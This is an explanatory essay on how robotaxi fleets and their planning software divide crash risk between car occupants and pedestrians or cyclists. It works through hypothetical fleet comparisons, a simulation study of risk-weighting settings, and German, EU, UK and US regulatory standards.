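Insurance can pay a person after an accident, but it doesn't settle whether it was fair to expose her to the risk. In Waymo's record so far, pedestrians and cyclists have become safer along with people in cars, so reducing total harm hasn't meant choosing between these groups. A different fleet, or a new version of the same software, could make one group safer at another's expense.

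### One town, three fleets

In the first invented town, 10,000 people travel by car and 2,000 walk or cycle. Three companies offer to run its robotaxis. Fleet A would halve total injuries but raise the risk to walkers and cyclists by 10%. Fleets B and C would drive more cautiously around people on foot, which would leave people in cars somewhat worse off.

| | Injured car occupants | Injured walkers and cyclists | Total |
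|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 (8 per 1,000) | 20 (10 per 1,000) | 100 |
| Fleet A | 28 (2.8 per 1,000) | 22 (11 per 1,000) | 50 |
| Fleet B | 34 (3.4 per 1,000) | 18 (9 per 1,000) | 52 |
| Fleet C | 48 (4.8 per 1,000) | 12 (6 per 1,000) | 60 |

Four common standards of fairness give different answers.

| Standard | Is Fleet A better than today? | Choice among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total harm | Yes | A |
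| No group made worse off | No | B or C |
| Priority to the most exposed | No, in the strict version | C |
| Winners compensate losers | Yes, if they really pay | A, with payments |

The standard of lowest total harm counts an injury the same whoever suffers it. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a driver or a cyclist would have good reason to choose Fleet A, which cuts the average risk from 8.3 per 1,000 to 4.2. But the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that adding up harm this way lets a large enough gain to some people justify any loss to someone else. The standard also doesn't distinguish between taking a risk for your own benefit and imposing the same risk on another person.

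The rule that **no group may be made worse off** excludes Fleet A, however many car occupants it saves. Every group has a reason to agree to this rule, because none has to accept more harm for another group's safety. Koopman similarly treats avoiding an increase in net harm as a bare minimum, and also wants companies to avoid "risk hot spots". In this town, following the rule means choosing Fleet B, which has only two more injuries a year than Fleet A.

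The rule can lead to more injuries overall if Fleet B isn't ready. Waiting a year for it would prevent 2 injuries to pedestrians or cyclists, but 52 more car occupants would be hurt. *Self-Driving Vehicles* (Lundgren, Hansson and Belin, 2021) warns that a low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. Whether anyone counts as worse off also depends on how we define the groups. Fleet B might cut pedestrian injuries from 12 to 8 but raise cyclist injuries from 8 to 10, so cyclists are worse off even though injuries across the two groups fall. If the groups are small enough, almost any change makes one of them worse off.

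Reducing the risk to walkers and cyclists arguably matters more, because they face the highest risk today and have no car body to protect them. Under the strict version of this view, only the risk to the most exposed group counts, so Fleet C is best. A milder version gives extra weight to injuries to walkers and cyclists. Fleet A is best if one of their injuries counts for less than 1.5 times an injury to a car occupant, Fleet B if it counts for between 1.5 and 2.3 times, and Fleet C above that. Fleet A is still better than keeping today's traffic unless the weight is above 26.

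The right weight is hard to determine. The strict version doesn't require choosing one, but it would allow any number of extra injuries in cars to make walking slightly safer, as long as walking remained the more dangerous way to travel. It would also allow a change that left one group worse off, such as one that raised car occupants' risk from 4 to 4.4 per 1,000 while cutting walkers' risk from 10 to 5.

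If an injury costs $30,000, Fleet A saves car travellers $156 each per year and costs walkers and cyclists $30 each. Every car traveller could pay $6 to compensate them fully and still be $150 better off. The town would then have the fewest injuries, and neither group would lose money on average.

Money can't undo a death or a permanent injury, though, and it helps injured people only if they actually receive it. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Nobody can tell which 2 of the 22 injured walkers and cyclists would have been safe without Fleet A, but paying all 22 in full would cost each car traveller $66, which is still less than she gains. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first would cover many of these people, but only those injured by an automated vehicle.

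### Risk without any benefit

The philosopher Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes starting the analysis by identifying people's roles. Someone can be exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and some combinations of these roles are ethically troubling. A robotaxi passenger has all three roles, since she faces the risk, gets the ride and chose to take it. The company decides and benefits, but its managers face no extra danger from running the fleet. A cyclist who never rides in a robotaxi may be exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or deciding about it.

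Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. The right can't be absolute, because that would forbid nearly all driving. In his view, imposing a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed, and a benefit to other people, however large, isn't enough.

By this test, Fleet A may be fair to many people who sometimes walk. Suppose each person's risk depends on how she divides her trips between walking and going by car. Someone who makes half her trips by car would see her risk fall from 9 per 1,000 to 6.9, and anyone who makes more than about 16% of her trips by car would be safer overall. People who almost always walk or cycle, perhaps because they can't afford a car or a robotaxi, would face more risk. Cheap rides could let some of them share the benefit,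 while a more cautious fleet would protect them without requiring them to ride.

### How software divides the risk

The choice between fleets like A and B is partly a programming decision. Suppose a robotaxi is passing between a cyclist and a concrete barrier. Moving away from the cyclist protects him but brings the car closer to the barrier.

| Path | Risk to passengers | Risk to cyclist | Total |
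|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| In the middle | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Close to the barrier | 8 | 3 | 11 |

A car programmed to protect only its passengers passes close to the cyclist. If it is programmed to protect only the cyclist, it drives close to the barrier, where the total risk is highest. If it gives both equal weight, it stays in the middle.

In February 2026, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested these three approaches in simulated traffic. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, which depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. The risk can differ between the two sides. A cyclist would suffer more than the people in a car, and a driver with the automated car in her blind spot can't predict what it will do. The planning software therefore calculates two costs:

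egoistic cost = average risk to the automated car from each other road user

altruistic cost = average risk to each other road user from the automated car

The collective cost is the average of the two. Several times a second, the software predicts how traffic will move over a short period. It then looks for the path with the lowest combined cost, which also includes penalties for straying from the planned route and speed. The car makes the first move on that path, and the software plans again.

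In one scenario, the car turned left at a junction before another vehicle arrived when it used the egoistic setting, but waited when it used the collective or altruistic setting. Across all the scenarios, the collective setting cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5–8.7%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk cost. It put the car at much more risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective setting did.

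The collective setting aims for the lowest total harm. Because it adds up risks, it could expose one cyclist to more danger if that protected other people enough. A company would have to give cyclists' risk more weight to prioritize them, and set a risk limit for each group to protect them all. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention an earlier planner that combined four ethical principles, and they note critics' objection that some of these principles can conflict.

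The simulations are better evidence that programming can shift risk than of how many injuries it would prevent. Of the 683 scenarios, 618 were hand-crafted and only 65 came from recorded traffic. The other vehicles didn't react to the automated car, so none of them braked for it or took advantage of its caution. The researchers also chose how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements. The collective setting was designed to reduce total risk, so its good performance on that measure isn't surprising.

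The calculation also leaves out collisions between other road users. Near the Golden Gate Bridge, a stopped Waymo led an SUV to swerve into a pickup. The risk of those two vehicles colliding would not have counted in any of the three settings.

Companies may not choose the fairest setting on their own. In *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), Berkey doubts that firms will follow ethical limits that reduce their profits, because they are organised to give customers what they want. The customer is the passenger who pays for the ride, not the cyclist outside. But a company that has to compensate injured cyclists, or fears a ban after hurting one, has some reason to protect them too.

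### What official bodies ask for

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) mainly judges automated driving by its average risk. Its second rule makes a licence depend on "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, which Fleet A would easily achieve. Its other rules protect particular people but don't set a separate risk limit for each group. Under these rules, automated cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

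The commission is stricter about how a car should behave when it can't avoid a crash. It says programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure". It compares this to vaccination, where everyone stands to benefit, although a few people will be harmed. Of the three fleets, only Fleet C would meet this condition of equal reduction, because it cuts both groups' risk by 40%. Fleet B cuts car occupants' risk by more than half but walkers' and cyclists' by only 10%.

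In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Fleet A would fail this standard, and B and C would meet it. The group also wanted automated vehicles to behave differently around vulnerable people to make up for their weaker protection. The recommendations had no legal force.

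Britain's test is somewhere in between. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The basic standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. Under the sixth principle, vehicles should improve safety for all, including by avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, they should interact safely with the people most at risk in a collision.

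The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". A minister could decide that a 10% increase in injuries to walkers and cyclists was proportionate if total injuries fell by half. But the draft also says that better overall safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group, which would rule out Fleet A. The final version should make clear which standard applies. The public could comment until 9 September, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The principles were still a draft the next day, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its support for them in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

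In the United States, NHTSA looks for a defect that it can link to a pattern of crashes or other losses, and has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk, as Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA could therefore order a recall because a car kept hitting cyclists, even if the car was safer than human drivers on average. But it might miss a small increase in risk without an identifiable defect.

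Testing each group separately takes a lot of data. Britain's draft sets no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over 271.3 million miles. A count that size can easily vary by 10 through chance, so it couldn't reliably reveal a 10% increase. Even with a perfect human benchmark, a 10% increase would stand out from normal variation only after about 400 expected crashes, or 1.2 billion miles. Until then, regulators would have to rely on simulations and track tests, or accept that they can only detect large increases.

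### Consent and access

Unlike a robotaxi's passenger, a cyclist beside it hasn't agreed to its presence, but he never agreed to share the road with human drivers either. A robotaxi that replaces a more dangerous driver reduces a risk he already faced. His lack of consent is therefore a much better objection to Fleet A, which adds to his risk, than to Fleet B.

A technology's popularity can't settle whether its risks are fair. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish between a technology that people accept and one whose risks are ethically acceptable, since people may accept a risk because they lack information or realistic alternatives. A waiting list for robotaxi rides shows that passengers want them, but not what pedestrians think of them.

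Since a city can't ask every pedestrian, elected representatives could decide for them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger and accessibility among the criteria for allowing driverless passenger services. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) complains that central government, not London's transport authority, is setting the timetable, and supports the committee's call for more local accountability. Local control would give residents more influence, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a minority. In the invented town, 10,000 of the 12,000 residents gain from Fleet A, so they could outvote the people it endangers.

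Where companies operate also affects who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. This is weak evidence that robotaxis are more dangerous there, because the district has an unusually large number of emergency calls. Nobody definitively showed that any of the 74 incidents harmed a person. But residents waiting for a fire engine bear the risk of a delay even if they can't afford to ride in a robotaxi.

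Some people may be unable to use robotaxis even if they can afford them. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, asks the government to consider digital exclusion, which could affect people who can't use a booking app. People who can't drive because of a disability could gain a great deal from robotaxis, but only if they can book one and get into it. Injury counts don't capture this benefit. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than driving, and weaken its funding. People who can't afford robotaxis might then lose their bus service.

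The German commission considers it ethically questionable to force people to use fully automated vehicles, and a general improvement in safety doesn't justify this by itself in its view. Drivers could therefore refuse to switch even if they endangered cyclists more than robotaxis would. Cyclists can't avoid human drivers or robotaxis unless they stay off the road or the city builds them a separate lane.
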